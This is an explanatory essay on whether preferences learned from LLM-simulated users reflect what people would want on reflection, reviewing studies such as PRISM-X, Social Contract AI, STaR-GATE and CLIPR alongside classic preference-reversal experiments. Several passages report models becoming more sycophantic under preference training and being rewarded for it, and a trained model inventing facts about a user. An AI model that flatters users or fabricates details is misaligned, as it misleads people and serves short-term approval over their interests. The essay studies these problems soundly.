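# Do Preferences Drawn from Simulated Users Match What People Would Say on Reflection?

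## What does it mean for a simulated preference to stand in for a reflective one?

Preference elicitation means getting a preference from someone, whether through a choice, a rating, a ranking, a price or an interview question. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have elicited preferences from people since at least the 1920s. In the last few years, researchers and companies have also put such questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, instructing them to speak and judge as a particular person would. A model in this role is called a simulated user. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) mentions commercial services that already offer synthetic personas for testing products. Some research goes further and has an assistant learn what people want from simulated behaviour alone. In *Social Contract AI*, for example, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues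 (2023) had an assistant infer preferences from the moves of simulated players in a bargaining game. When language models play both the user and the assistant, the set-up is called self-play.

Suppose someone pastes a draft grant application into the chat and asks such an assistant for comments. The assistant has to decide how blunt to be, but nobody has asked the applicant how blunt they want it to be. All it has is an instruction distilled from simulated conversations, in which a model playing applicants kept answering "be gentle". The same choice arises in real products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, lists "extremely blunt, harsh feedback" among the behaviours that are off by default and that a user can turn on.

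The simulated answer is "be gentle". The applicant's first answer is what they would say if the assistant simply asked, without prompting them to think again. Suppose that is "gentle" too, because it is eleven at night and the draft took a month. The applicant's reflective preference is what they would say with adequate information, enough time, and an awareness of their own inconsistencies. Perhaps the panel funds one proposal in ten, and perhaps the applicant complained only last week that a colleague's kind comments were useless. With all that in mind, they might well say "tear it apart".

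A simulation can differ from what the person says now, which can in turn differ from what they would say on reflection. In the example, the simulation copies the first answer perfectly and still leaves the applicant with the wrong kind of comments.

### What people say, what they do and what they would say

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which somebody prefers X to Y. "Gentle" is therefore an incomplete preference until we know the alternative. Someone who prefers gentle comments to blunt ones may not prefer them to a better chance of funding.

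A stated preference is what people report when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. If the applicant asks for gentle comments but, given a gentle set and a harsh set, works through only the harsh one, the two preferences differ. Such differences are large in practice. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models side by side without knowing which was which, then rank them, rate them and name the most they would pay for each. People's ratings and prices indicated the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Their explicit judgements matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30–39% of the time, where chance alone would give 25%.

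Neither a stated preference nor one revealed by behaviour is automatically a reflective one, so it would be a mistake to treat behaviour as the real preference and talk as noise. People often do things they later regret, and which model someone writes to first is thin evidence of what they would prefer on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in particular, noting that an action can satisfy a person's immediate preference and the person can still regret it afterwards.

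The reflective preference is the most difficult of the three to study because nobody can observe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, fully informed, calm and free of reasoning errors, and adds that there is no easy way to work out what those would be. Whether they are the right target is a separate dispute. Researchers therefore rely on approximations. The one that matters most here is the reconsidered answer, which researchers get by showing people a conflict among their earlier answers, letting them revise, and recording what they say. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) favours a different approximation, which is to ask once in the moment and again after the consequences have become visible. The two approximations can give different results, because an applicant who has just read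 the rejection letter knows an outcome that an applicant thinking hard the night before could not.

People may also have no preference until they are asked. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people in new contexts form concrete preferences by reflecting, and psychologists have long known of preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. If so, a person's first answer is partly a product of being asked, and a simulation that matches it reproduces the effect of the question as well as the person's own views.

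### Why agreement does not carry along the chain

Even if simulated answers match people's first answers fairly well, and first answers match reflective preferences fairly well, simulated answers may still match reflective preferences poorly. A short calculation for a two-way choice shows why.

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, each wants either gentle or blunt comments. The simulated answer matches the applicant's first answer for 70 of them and differs for 30. The first answer matches the reflective preference for 80 and differs for 20. These made-up figures represent fairly good agreement.

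With only two options, the simulated answer matches the reflective preference when both agree with the person's first answer or when both differ from it. For example, if the simulated answer is "gentle" and the first answer is "blunt", a reflective preference that differs from the first answer must also be "gentle".

Let x be the number of people with both misses. Then 30 − x people have only the simulation's miss and 20 − x have only their own. Those are all the disagreements, and they add up to 50 − 2x. Agreement is whatever remains:

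100 − (50 − 2x) = 50 + 2x

The value of x can range from 0 to 20, because only 20 people's first answers missed. Agreement can therefore range from 50% to 90%. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the simulation misses for 30% of those 20 people, so x is 6 and agreement is 62%.

| How the misses fall | Both | Simulation only | First answer only | Neither | Agreement with reflective preference |
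|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same person | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| Independently | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 62% |
| Together as often as possible | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 90% |

Suppose there are two options, simulated answers match people's first answers at rate p, and first answers match reflective ones at rate q. Simulated and reflective answers then agree at a rate between |p + q − 1| and 1 − |p − q|, or exactly pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if the two kinds of mismatch are independent. Even when both match rates are 90%, agreement is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. Under independence, having more than two options lowers agreement slightly, because two mismatches no longer always produce a match. For example, match rates of 70% and 80% give 62% agreement with two options, but 58% with four if wrong answers are spread evenly.

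At the bottom of the range, the simulation matches the reflective preference 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin flip. At the top, it could reach 90%, despite being right about first answers only 70% of the time. A simulation that reproduced every first answer would match the reflective preference exactly 80% of the time. Making a simulated user more faithful to what people say now can therefore make it a worse guide to what they would say on reflection.

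The answer depends on x, which in turn depends on whether the simulation makes the same mistakes as people or different ones. If it matches people's first answer whenever that answer is hasty, x is zero. There is some reason to fear that x is low. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people tended to prefer longer, more flattering and more specific replies, and simulated users did so about as strongly. If people would disown a taste for flattery after a moment's thought, simulated users share the error and cannot correct for it. Whether people would disown it is still open, since the experiment did not ask anyone to reconsider.

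The second link can't be taken for granted either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. Being asked again doesn't necessarily make people reflect, and while some of those changes were second thoughts, others were probably due to tiredness. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. Broad statements seem more stable. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that a description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own earlier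 description, and an assistant mostly faces particular cases.

### One person, a group or a ranking

So far, "stand in for" has meant matching each person's reflective preference, but often that is more than a decision requires. A company choosing a default tone needs to know what share of its users prefer a gentle one, and a lab choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know only which one people like better.

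A simulation can reproduce a group's answers exactly and still be wrong about many of the individuals in it. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants give "gentle" as their first answer and 40 give "blunt", and the simulation also produces 60 and 40. If it assigned those answers at random, it would match individuals only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). With the worst possible assignment, it would match just 20 of them.

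Early work in this field tried to match the opinions of groups. In *Mind the Gaps*, a paper from a company that builds audience simulations, Dahiya (2026) describes how Argyle and colleagues gave a language model the backgrounds of real survey respondents and reproduced the spread of opinion in many subgroups. They called this algorithmic fidelity, but did not test whether the model predicted any individual's answers correctly. Later attempts to simulate specific people have been less successful. In one large study that Dahiya summarises, the answers "digital twins" gave to new material had a correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they were modelled on, and drifted toward the population average.

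The simulated half of *PRISM-X* demonstrates this most clearly. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model long since surpassed by newer ones, each participant's demographics, self-description and stated wishes for AI behaviour, and had it rank the same four models in that person's place. They then compared the two sets of rankings at both levels.

| What the simulation had to do | Overall scores of the four models (correlation with the human scores) | Naming one person's favourite |
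|---|---|---|
| Judge the person's own conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| Hold its own conversations, then judge | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| Benchmark | 1.00 for a perfect match | 25% by luck; 68.8% for people's own consistency |

The 68.8% self-consistency ceiling is how often a person's favourite by rating was also their favourite by ranking in the same session. A simulation can't fairly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with themselves. Even so, 32.3% is much closer to chance than to that ceiling.

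The same simulation can be nearly perfect at scoring models overall and nearly useless at predicting one person's preferences, mostly because individual errors cancel out in an average when they don't favour any particular model. The simulated users that held their own conversations ranked whichever model came first in the list top 44.9% of the time, and the one that came last only 7.2%. This bias ruins predictions about individuals, but the researchers had shuffled the order, so it helped each model about equally and hardly affected the overall scores. The 0.99 correlation also calls for some caution because it is based on four points, and the simulation that produced it reversed the order of the top two models, though people had separated them only slightly.

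Averaging removes scattered errors but not errors that people make in the same direction, and the gap between first answers and reflective preferences could easily be of the second kind. In the earlier example, 60 applicants say "gentle" and 40 say "blunt". If 20 of the 60 would switch to "blunt" on reflection and no one else would change their mind, first answers would still be right for 80% of applicants, but on reflection a 60 to 40 majority would prefer "blunt". A simulation that perfectly reproduced the first answers would therefore be wrong about what the majority prefers on reflection.

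### When an assistant acts on the answer

Checking a simulated preference against satisfaction scores would tend to confirm it, even if the person would reject it on reflection. If an assistant softens its comments on an application because of a simulated preference for gentle feedback, the applicant may enjoy the remarks, miss the hole in the budget and rate the conversation highly. Unlike a pollster, who can compare a forecast with the election result, the assistant may never get a signal that it was wrong. In *PRISM-X*, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, with length and other traits held constant. The models trained on people's preferences were also more sycophantic than those without that training.

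At least one developer has written a reflective standard into its guidance. Askell and colleagues say reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is reliance a person "would endorse on reflection", and they warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term. Evidence that simulated users match people's first answers does not show that an assistant meets this standard.

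People can also misjudge what others want. Abi-Esber and colleagues (2022), in *"Just letting you know …" Underestimating others' desire for constructive feedback*, ran five experiments with 1,984 participants and found that people underestimate how much others want to hear what is wrong. In a pilot study, only 2.6% of people told a survey administrator about the food or lipstick on the administrator's face. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*, the underestimate grew with the consequences of staying silent. This research is about people, so it offers a parallel to language models but no evidence about them. It shows that someone can sincerely believe another person wants gentle feedback and be wrong, especially when frank feedback would help most.

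The kind of fidelity an assistant needs depends on how it uses the simulated answer. Even if a simulation correctly predicts that applicants split 60–40, an assistant that follows the majority preference for everyone will fail 40 in 100. An assistant that claims to know what a particular applicant wants therefore has to match that individual's preference, which is where simulations have done worst. If the assistant is only commenting on a draft, a wrong guess does limited damage because the applicant can always ask for a harsher reading. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* describes personalisation that extends to autonomous agents acting on a user's behalf. If such an agent submits the application itself, the applicant reflects only after the deadline, when it is too late to change the application.

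## How do systems learn preferences from simulated users and write them into a prompt?

In these systems, one language model plays the user while another reads the conversations and writes down what users seem to want. For the grant applicants, the procedure could go like this:

1. A developer gives a language model a persona or a policy, such as "you are a first-time applicant and criticism makes you nervous".
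2. The model discusses a draft with the assistant, or works through some task with other simulated users.
3. A second model receives the transcripts and the assistant's current instructions.
4. The second model writes new instructions, for example "open with praise and keep criticism gentle".
5. The assistant follows the new instructions in the next batch of conversations, and the cycle starts again.

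The final output is a distilled prompt, a short text in which a model has summarised the patterns in many conversations. The assistant's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. This keeps computing costs low, and anyone can read the prompt and delete any line they disagree with.

In this example, the developer decided in step 1 that the applicant was nervous, and by step 4 that decision had become a finding about what applicants want. Some other systems have a real person in step 2, and at least one builds its personas from records of real users.

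### An assistant that rewrites its own instructions

In April 2023, Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, published Meta-Prompt, an early version of the rewriting half of this loop, with a real person as the user. The agent starts with no instructions. After each conversation, it follows a fixed text, the meta-prompt, to criticise its own performance and revise its instructions, considering what to remember about this user and whether there are things the user always wants. The stated goal is to satisfy the user in as few interactions as possible. The agent keeps only its instructions between conversations.

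LangChain's *Meta-Prompt*, a version built with that popular toolkit for language-model applications, includes a complete run. Someone asked for a systematic argument for always eating pasta with olives. They rejected the first answer because it wasn't a poem and the second because it wasn't "piratey enough", and after the third they said the task had failed. The model inferred that the user wanted "a poem or pirate-speak" and added this to its instructions, along with the request about olives. In the next conversation, the assistant began with a poem in pirate dialect. The user found it too long and the shortened version not poetic enough, then accepted the third attempt.

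The loop does learn something, but the instructions it produced are not quite right. The user asked for a poem and pirate talk, but the instructions say "or". They also cover only pasta with olives, so they don't help with any other request. The complaint about length is missing from the instructions because the program stops as soon as the user declares success.

The goal of satisfying people quickly also favours first answers. If an applicant objects that the comments on a draft are too harsh, the fastest way to end the objections is to add "be gentler" to the instructions. Nothing in the process encourages the applicant to reconsider, and the assistant will start out gentle next time even if the applicant no longer wants that.

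### Simulated players with assigned policies

Later in 2023, Fränken, Goodman and colleagues replaced the person with simulated users in their bargaining experiment, Social Contract AI. They started from Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles for an assistant to follow. They wanted an assistant whose only fixed principle was to find out the group's norms and act on them.

The test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Each simulated user was a separate copy of GPT-4 with a fixed policy, which was selfish, altruistic or fair. The assistant, also GPT-4, began with a random policy.

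In each round, the simulated users played eight games among themselves and two with the assistant, which proposed in one and responded in the other. Another copy of GPT-4 then read the games and rewrote the assistant's policy. While playing, the assistant could see only its current policy, not the earlier games or the goal of matching the group. The researchers ran each setting 20 times, for five rounds each, and compared the shares of the pot offered by the assistant and the simulated users.

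Selfish users offered 0% and altruistic users 100%. After a single revision of its policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs.

Several features of the set-up made this easier. The researchers turned off the randomness in GPT-4's output, so users with the same policy behaved alike. They also told the rewriting model in its prompt that the players followed some principle, and encouraged it to push the assistant "TO THE EXTREME". This helps when the right answer is 0% or 100%, but it would exaggerate the views of a group whose members mostly want something in between. GPT-4 also tended to make fair offers already, so matching a group of fair players took little learning.

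Fränken and colleagues also mixed selfish and altruistic users. When 80% of the users were selfish, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish assistant and about 20% with an altruistic one. Groups split 50–50 and 20–80 gave corresponding results. The researchers conclude that the assistant can learn a distribution of policies. This is true across the 20 runs, but within each run the assistant learned a single policy and applied it to everyone.

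For the people on the receiving end, that is worse than simply following the majority. A selfish assistant matches 80% of this group and an altruistic one matches 20%. If 80% of runs produce the former and 20% the latter, the average match is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

An assistant that always adopted the majority's policy would match 80% of users. A developer who ran the loop once and deployed the resulting prompt would have roughly a one-in-five chance of giving everybody the minority's preference. Fränken and colleagues suggest having the assistant learn several policies within a run, which would help only if it could also identify which user it was dealing with.

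#### From dollars to medicine

The learned policy was also fragile. After learning from selfish users who split dollars, the assistant made selfish offers when it split dollars too. But when the researchers switched the currency to grams of medicine, its offers depended strongly on its default, which they had arbitrarily set to altruistic. In a side experiment where they asked for its reasons, the assistant kept 40 of 48 dollars but gave away 22 of 33 litres of baby formula, citing the well-being of infants.

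This clearly fails to recover the users' policy, since "be selfish when making offers" makes no exception for medicine. But it may not be a bad guess about real people. Someone who drives a hard bargain over $48 might well give most of the baby formula away, and might be appalled by an assistant that didn't. We can't tell from the experiment, because the simulated users had no views about formula beyond the policy in their prompt.

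Learning also slowed when the users' tone clashed with their policy. In one example, an altruistic but rude player handed over all 16 dollars and called the recipient an "ungrateful swine". With such players, the assistant's offers moved towards the player's policy but didn't fully match it after five rounds. Selfish players who used flattery caused a similar delay. Real people's words and behaviour clash too, but they may not have a single underlying policy to find, as these players did.

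### Training a model to ask

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to train a model to ask better questions. The training changed the model's weights and did not distill preferences into a prompt.

GPT-4 wrote 110 short personas. One was Zara, an astrophysicist who works at a research station in the Andes and sails to relax. A model called the Roleplayer took on a persona and made a request, such as how to prepare for a job interview. The Questioner, the model in training, could not see the persona and had up to three turns to ask about it. An Oracle, also GPT-4, saw the persona and the request but not the conversation, and wrote a reference answer. Each of the two training sets paired 250 requests with 50 personas, and the test set paired 50 requests with 10 personas, for a total of 25,500 combinations.

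For each training combination they simulated ten conversations and kept the one that made the Oracle's answer most predictable. In symbols, they kept the conversation s that maximised

log p(g | t, s)

where t is the request, g is the Oracle's answer and p is the probability that the original, untrained Questioner assigns to that answer. If Zara mentions that she struggles to explain her work simply, an answer about practising plain explanations becomes less surprising, so the question that drew this out scores well. The Questioner then trained on the winning questions and on its own final replies. Both parts were necessary. When it trained on questions alone, it forgot how to answer and just kept asking. When it trained on the Oracle's answers, it began making things up, and advised Zara to rehearse with a pet python she didn't have.

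After two rounds of training, the new model's replies beat the original model's on 72% of the test tasks. But GPT-4 judged the replies, and it had also written the personas and the reference answers. The personas are mostly life stories and contain little about the interview advice a person would like, so the Oracle's answers rest on guesses. Its answer to Zara, an astrophysicist, compares unexpected interview questions to the mysterious letters she has been receiving. Some people would enjoy that comparison and others would find it irritating, but the study did not ask any real astrophysicists.

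The win rate also fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that those models may have been worse at role-playing. The Questioner may also have adapted to the specific model that played the user during its training, which would be a concern for using it with real people.

Still, training a Questioner on simulated users is safer than writing their preferences into a prompt. A Questioner trained on unrealistic users might ask clumsy questions, but it asks each real applicant how blunt to be. The applicant's first answer may not match what they would say on reflection, but it is their own answer and not a simulated user's.

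### Rules, hidden settings and real messages

By 2026, the prompt-rewriting loop had become standard engineering practice. OpenAI's developer guide *Self-Evolving Agents* describes a cycle of feedback, meta-prompting and evaluation, where the feedback can come from people or a language model judge. Researchers have moved on to studying what the system should write down and when it should revise it.

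*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, a system that keeps a numbered list of rules about each user. CLIPR looks through example tasks for choices that depend on taste, such as hot or cold drinks, asks the user about them, and turns the answers into rules. In one conversation, a person wanted no caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR wrote the rule as "after lunch". Small errors like this can build up as a system condenses more conversations. CLIPR asks again only if its accuracy drops unusually far below its running average, and it accepts a revised rule only if it does at least as well on the decisions the user has already judged.

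In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 played the users. The researchers gave it a fixed preference profile for each set of tasks and told it not to invent any others. They derived the right answers from the same profile. On ambiguous kitchen requests, CLIPR chose the right option 83.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for models that knew nothing about the user. On tidying a house, the figures were 47.8% and 28.0%. Rules that one model had learned often worked for other models, which suggests they captured something about the profile and weren't just wording that suited one model. Hyk and Saisubramanian say these experiments do not test whether the profiles resemble real people's preferences.

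They also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. On kitchen tasks similar to the examples, CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time, against 69.5% for a system that reread the whole conversation before each decision. On less familiar tasks the two were nearly level, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Of the participants, 96.7% agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. This is much better evidence about people than the simulations provide. But the researchers held the preference profile fixed so that shifting preferences wouldn't affect the comparison between systems, which is sensible but means the study could not detect a change of mind.

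CLIPR's simulated users answer direct questions, but those in *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test environment, must show what they want without saying it. *PrefIx* defines 31 settings for how someone might like to work with an agent, such as wanting to confirm every step. GPT-4.1 played a user with one of these settings and was told not to state it. Agents that could read a sample of earlier interaction and were told to infer the preference from it scored 3.88 out of 5 on matching the preference, compared with 3.28 for agents with neither the sample nor the instruction. The gain averaged 18.5%, but ranged from 4.1% to 32.2% across models. Since the higher-scoring agents had both, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

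Language models scored the interactions, and five volunteers rated 20 of them as a check. The volunteers' ratings of preference matching correlated with the models' at 0.75, so the models seem to have been reasonable judges of whether an agent suited a given setting. The volunteers did not judge whether anyone would want that setting.

#### Fitting the simulated user to real messages

These simulations all start with an invented user, whereas AutoInteract, a system from Meta and several universities, starts with real conversations between software developers and coding agents. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, cut each conversation off at some point and had a model write the developer's next message. Another model call compared that message with the developer's real one, scored the match on things like intent, length and reaction to the assistant, and described the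 differences. An automatic optimiser used those descriptions to rewrite the simulated user's prompt, and kept a revision if it improved the score.

Here the distilled prompt describes how users behave and is given to the simulated user, not the assistant. The researchers also had a model write a profile of each real developer, covering habits such as how often they push back or change their requirements. They then generated more profiles, but kept only those with combinations of traits that occurred among the real developers.

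AutoInteract rewards the assistant for passing software tests as it trains with these simulated users, so it teaches the assistant to handle people's requests without trying to learn what people prefer. The realistic users seem to help. A small model trained with them averaged 34.0 across three coding benchmarks, compared with 32.0 when the researchers used a fixed, unfitted prompt without the profiles. Replacing the software tests with a model's judgement lowered the average much further, to 25.0. These scores measure how well the assistant codes, so they are only indirect evidence that the simulated developers resemble real ones.

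Later steps also make the simulated developers less like the real ones. The simulated developers can see the reference solution, which someone asking for help normally can't. The system also keeps only conversations that are hard for the model in training but manageable for a stronger one, which makes them good training material but poor evidence of what typical users are like. At first, it accepted just 9.4% of the conversations about self-contained programming problems, mostly because the rest were too easy.

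### What recovering an assigned preference proves

In Social Contract AI, PrefIx and the simulated half of the CLIPR study, researchers choose a preference, have a model act it out, and check whether the system can identify it. Success shows that the system can infer a preference from behaviour, but not that any person has that preference.

Suppose a developer assigns "prefers gentle comments" to 100 simulated applicants, and the system recovers it from all of them. The recovery score is 100% whether 90% or 10% of real applicants would also say "gentle", so it doesn't show how many of them the resulting prompt would suit. To find out, someone has to ask real applicants or, as *PRISM-X* did, compare simulated judgements with real ones.

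The same circularity undercuts one of the hopes for Social Contract AI. Fränken and colleagues offer it as an alternative to having a team of researchers write an assistant's constitution. But in their experiment, researchers wrote the players' policies, so a small team still chose the values, which the assistant then inferred from a game. If real people played the games, the method could serve its purpose, but then the preferences would come from those people and the simulation would only have tested the method.

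Testing with assigned preferences is useful because it shows when a system has misread a user. With real people, it can be hard to tell whether the system failed or the person was inconsistent. A system that can't find a preference that a simulated user expresses in every message is unlikely to find one in a tired applicant who contradicts themselves. The failures in these experiments are therefore more informative than the successes. The trouble with rude altruists probably carries over to real people, who often send mixed signals, but the quick match with players who always offer 0% or 100% may not.

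Simulated users also can't revise their assigned preferences. They are instructed never to invent anything beyond the profile, which keeps the answer key valid but prevents them from saying "actually, now that I see it, I'd like the blunt version". Recovery experiments therefore don't measure how well a simulation matches people's first answers, or how well those answers match what people would prefer on reflection.

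### Where real people come in

The systems use human data at very different points, and several use almost none.

| System | Source of the user's preferences or habits | Human data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Prompt, LangChain | The person typing | A live user in the conversation | The user says the task succeeded |
| Social Contract AI, Fränken and colleagues | Policies the researchers assigned | None in the games | Offers match the simulated users' |
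| STaR-GATE, Andukuri and colleagues | Personas GPT-4 wrote | None in the conversations or the judging | GPT-4 prefers the new reply |
| PrefIx, Li and colleagues | One of 31 assigned settings | Five volunteers who checked the scoring | Language models' ratings |
| CLIPR simulations, Hyk and Saisubramanian | A fixed profile for each set of tasks | Tasks that people wrote | Choices match the profile |
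| CLIPR user study, Hyk and Saisubramanian | Conversations with participants | 30 people who answered questions and rated the systems | Accuracy, effort and agreement with the rules |
| AutoInteract, Li and colleagues | Profiles and a prompt fitted to real developers | Past conversations, used to build the simulated user | Software tests |

AutoInteract is the only one of these systems that builds its simulated users from records of how particular developers behaved. Even a simulated user that matched those records perfectly would reproduce only the developers' first answers, since what they type next is often a quick reaction to what the agent just did.

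CLIPR comes closest to asking people to reconsider. When a user's verdicts stop matching the rules, the system can ask another question, which could be used to point out that the user's choices conflict with what they said earlier. But Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use. They treat a mismatch as a mistake in the rules, so CLIPR corrects its list of rules.

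## Do people have settled preferences for a question to uncover?

Asking whether a simulated user matches someone's preference assumes that the person has one. Economists usually also assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. An applicant who prefers blunt comments to gentle ones should pick the blunt set from a pair, rate it higher and be willing to pay more for it. Psychologists have known a simple way to make people violate this assumption since 1971.

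### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as this one:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

A bet's expected value is the average result over many plays. To get it, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

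Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

The bets are worth almost the same on average, so it's reasonable to prefer either. But it's inconsistent to choose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No one actually gambled. For the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in detail, the answers came out like this:

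| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| Total | 11.6% | 88.4% | 100% |

Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students didn't seem indifferent when choosing. Their preferences averaged 2.94 in strength on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and were just as strong when students went on to reverse them.

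Perhaps the students were just careless. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that the true preference is for the safer bet in a proportion p of cases, and that people misreport it at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. If a and b are the top two cells of the table and c and d the two below them, this model implies

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so errors of this kind can't have produced the table. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

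In the second experiment, students stated the highest price they would pay to play each bet, which made reversals less common. Sellers had asked an average of $3.56 more than the expected value for long shots, whereas buyers offered roughly the expected value. Even so, 46 of the 66 students made the expected reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one. Across the experiment's 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses strongly affected which bet students chose but not their prices, while the size of the possible wins affected prices but not choices.

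In the third experiment, 14 students played with real money on a roulette wheel. After a student named a selling price for a bet, a spin of the wheel produced an offer. The student sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as the price, and otherwise had to play it. The best strategy was to name the lowest price they would really accept, since any other price risked losing a good sale or making a bad one. The students went through every choice and every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the final round. Six of them still reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes.

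One student's answers are hard to attribute to carelessness. According to a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted, he chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times, yet he always priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points, compared with 400 for the safer bet.

### The economists try to make it go away

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that preference reversals came from weak incentives, confusion or some other flaw in the experiments. One group of students answered for a flat fee and another played for real money. When students chose the safer bet, those on a flat fee still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time, and those playing for real money did so 70% of the time.

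Grether and Plott also tested whether the words "selling price" had made people haggle. They asked some students what amount of money would be just as good as the bet, without mentioning a sale, and the reversals persisted. Experience with gambling didn't remove them either. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work in Las Vegas for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, and casino patrons reversed too, even on bets that would lose them money on average.

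### Why a price and a choice come apart

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. For the safer bet, the $4 prize is already about the right price. For the long shot, they have to adjust from $16 to about $4, and they tend to stop too soon. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, because people can compare the odds and the prizes directly.

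Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, generalized this into a principle called scale compatibility. A feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so a bet's dollar payoffs count for more when people price the bet than when they choose between bets.

Tversky and colleagues also had to rule out another explanation for the reversals, that people's preferences are circular. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The researchers also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, say $5. If this person prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot, their choices are circular. But if they prefer $5 to the long shot, their $6 price for it was too high. Overpricing the long shot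 alone accounted for about two thirds of the reversals, and circular choices for only about a tenth.

A similar reversal occurred when people compared payments due at different times. They may choose a smaller payment soon over a larger one much later, yet put a higher price on the larger one.

Scale compatibility isn't specific to gambling, so it might affect other preferences. If an assistant asks an applicant to rate comments for "supportiveness", gentleness may count for more than it would if the applicant picked a set of comments to work from.

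### Constructed or discovered?

Psychologists and economists drew different lessons from all this. Paul Slovic, in a 1995 article and a 2006 book edited with Sarah Lichtenstein, concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, people don't have a ready-made ranking of every pair of bets. They look for a reason to pick one when asked to choose, and for a number to start from when asked for a price. The two methods can therefore produce different answers, and neither has to be the person's real preference.

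In 1996, Charles Plott proposed what became known as the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences, but that their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With practice, feedback and a reason to care, they work out what they want and their answers become stable.

Plott's own results with Grether fit this view poorly, since paying people made reversals more common. But money is only one of the conditions, and a student pricing a dozen bets for the first time has had little practice. Cox and Grether (1996) studied the problem again in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, using markets as well as incentives, and Collins and James (2015) credit them with reducing the number of reversals.

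The discovered view predicts fewer reversals after practice, but finding fewer doesn't prove it. In a market, people also learn which bids make or lose money and what others will pay. Someone who has seen a long shot sell for $4 several times may stop asking $8 for it. They may have discovered what the bet was worth to them all along, or just adopted the market price. A constructed preference can also become consistent once a person has an earlier answer to reuse.

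Many of the choices an assistant faces don't come with this sort of practice. Someone who applies for one grant a year, and waits months to hear the result, gets little feedback on whether gentle comments served them well. Reflection also differs from practice, because people can spot a conflict among their answers without living through the consequences. Experiments that pointed out such conflicts to people are therefore the better test of whether a reversal survives reflection.

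### How much of it could be noise?

Both views assume that the reversals show a real difference between choices and prices. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) question this in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. People with perfectly stable preferences still make errors, and if they make more errors in one task than the other, their reversals can mostly go in one direction.

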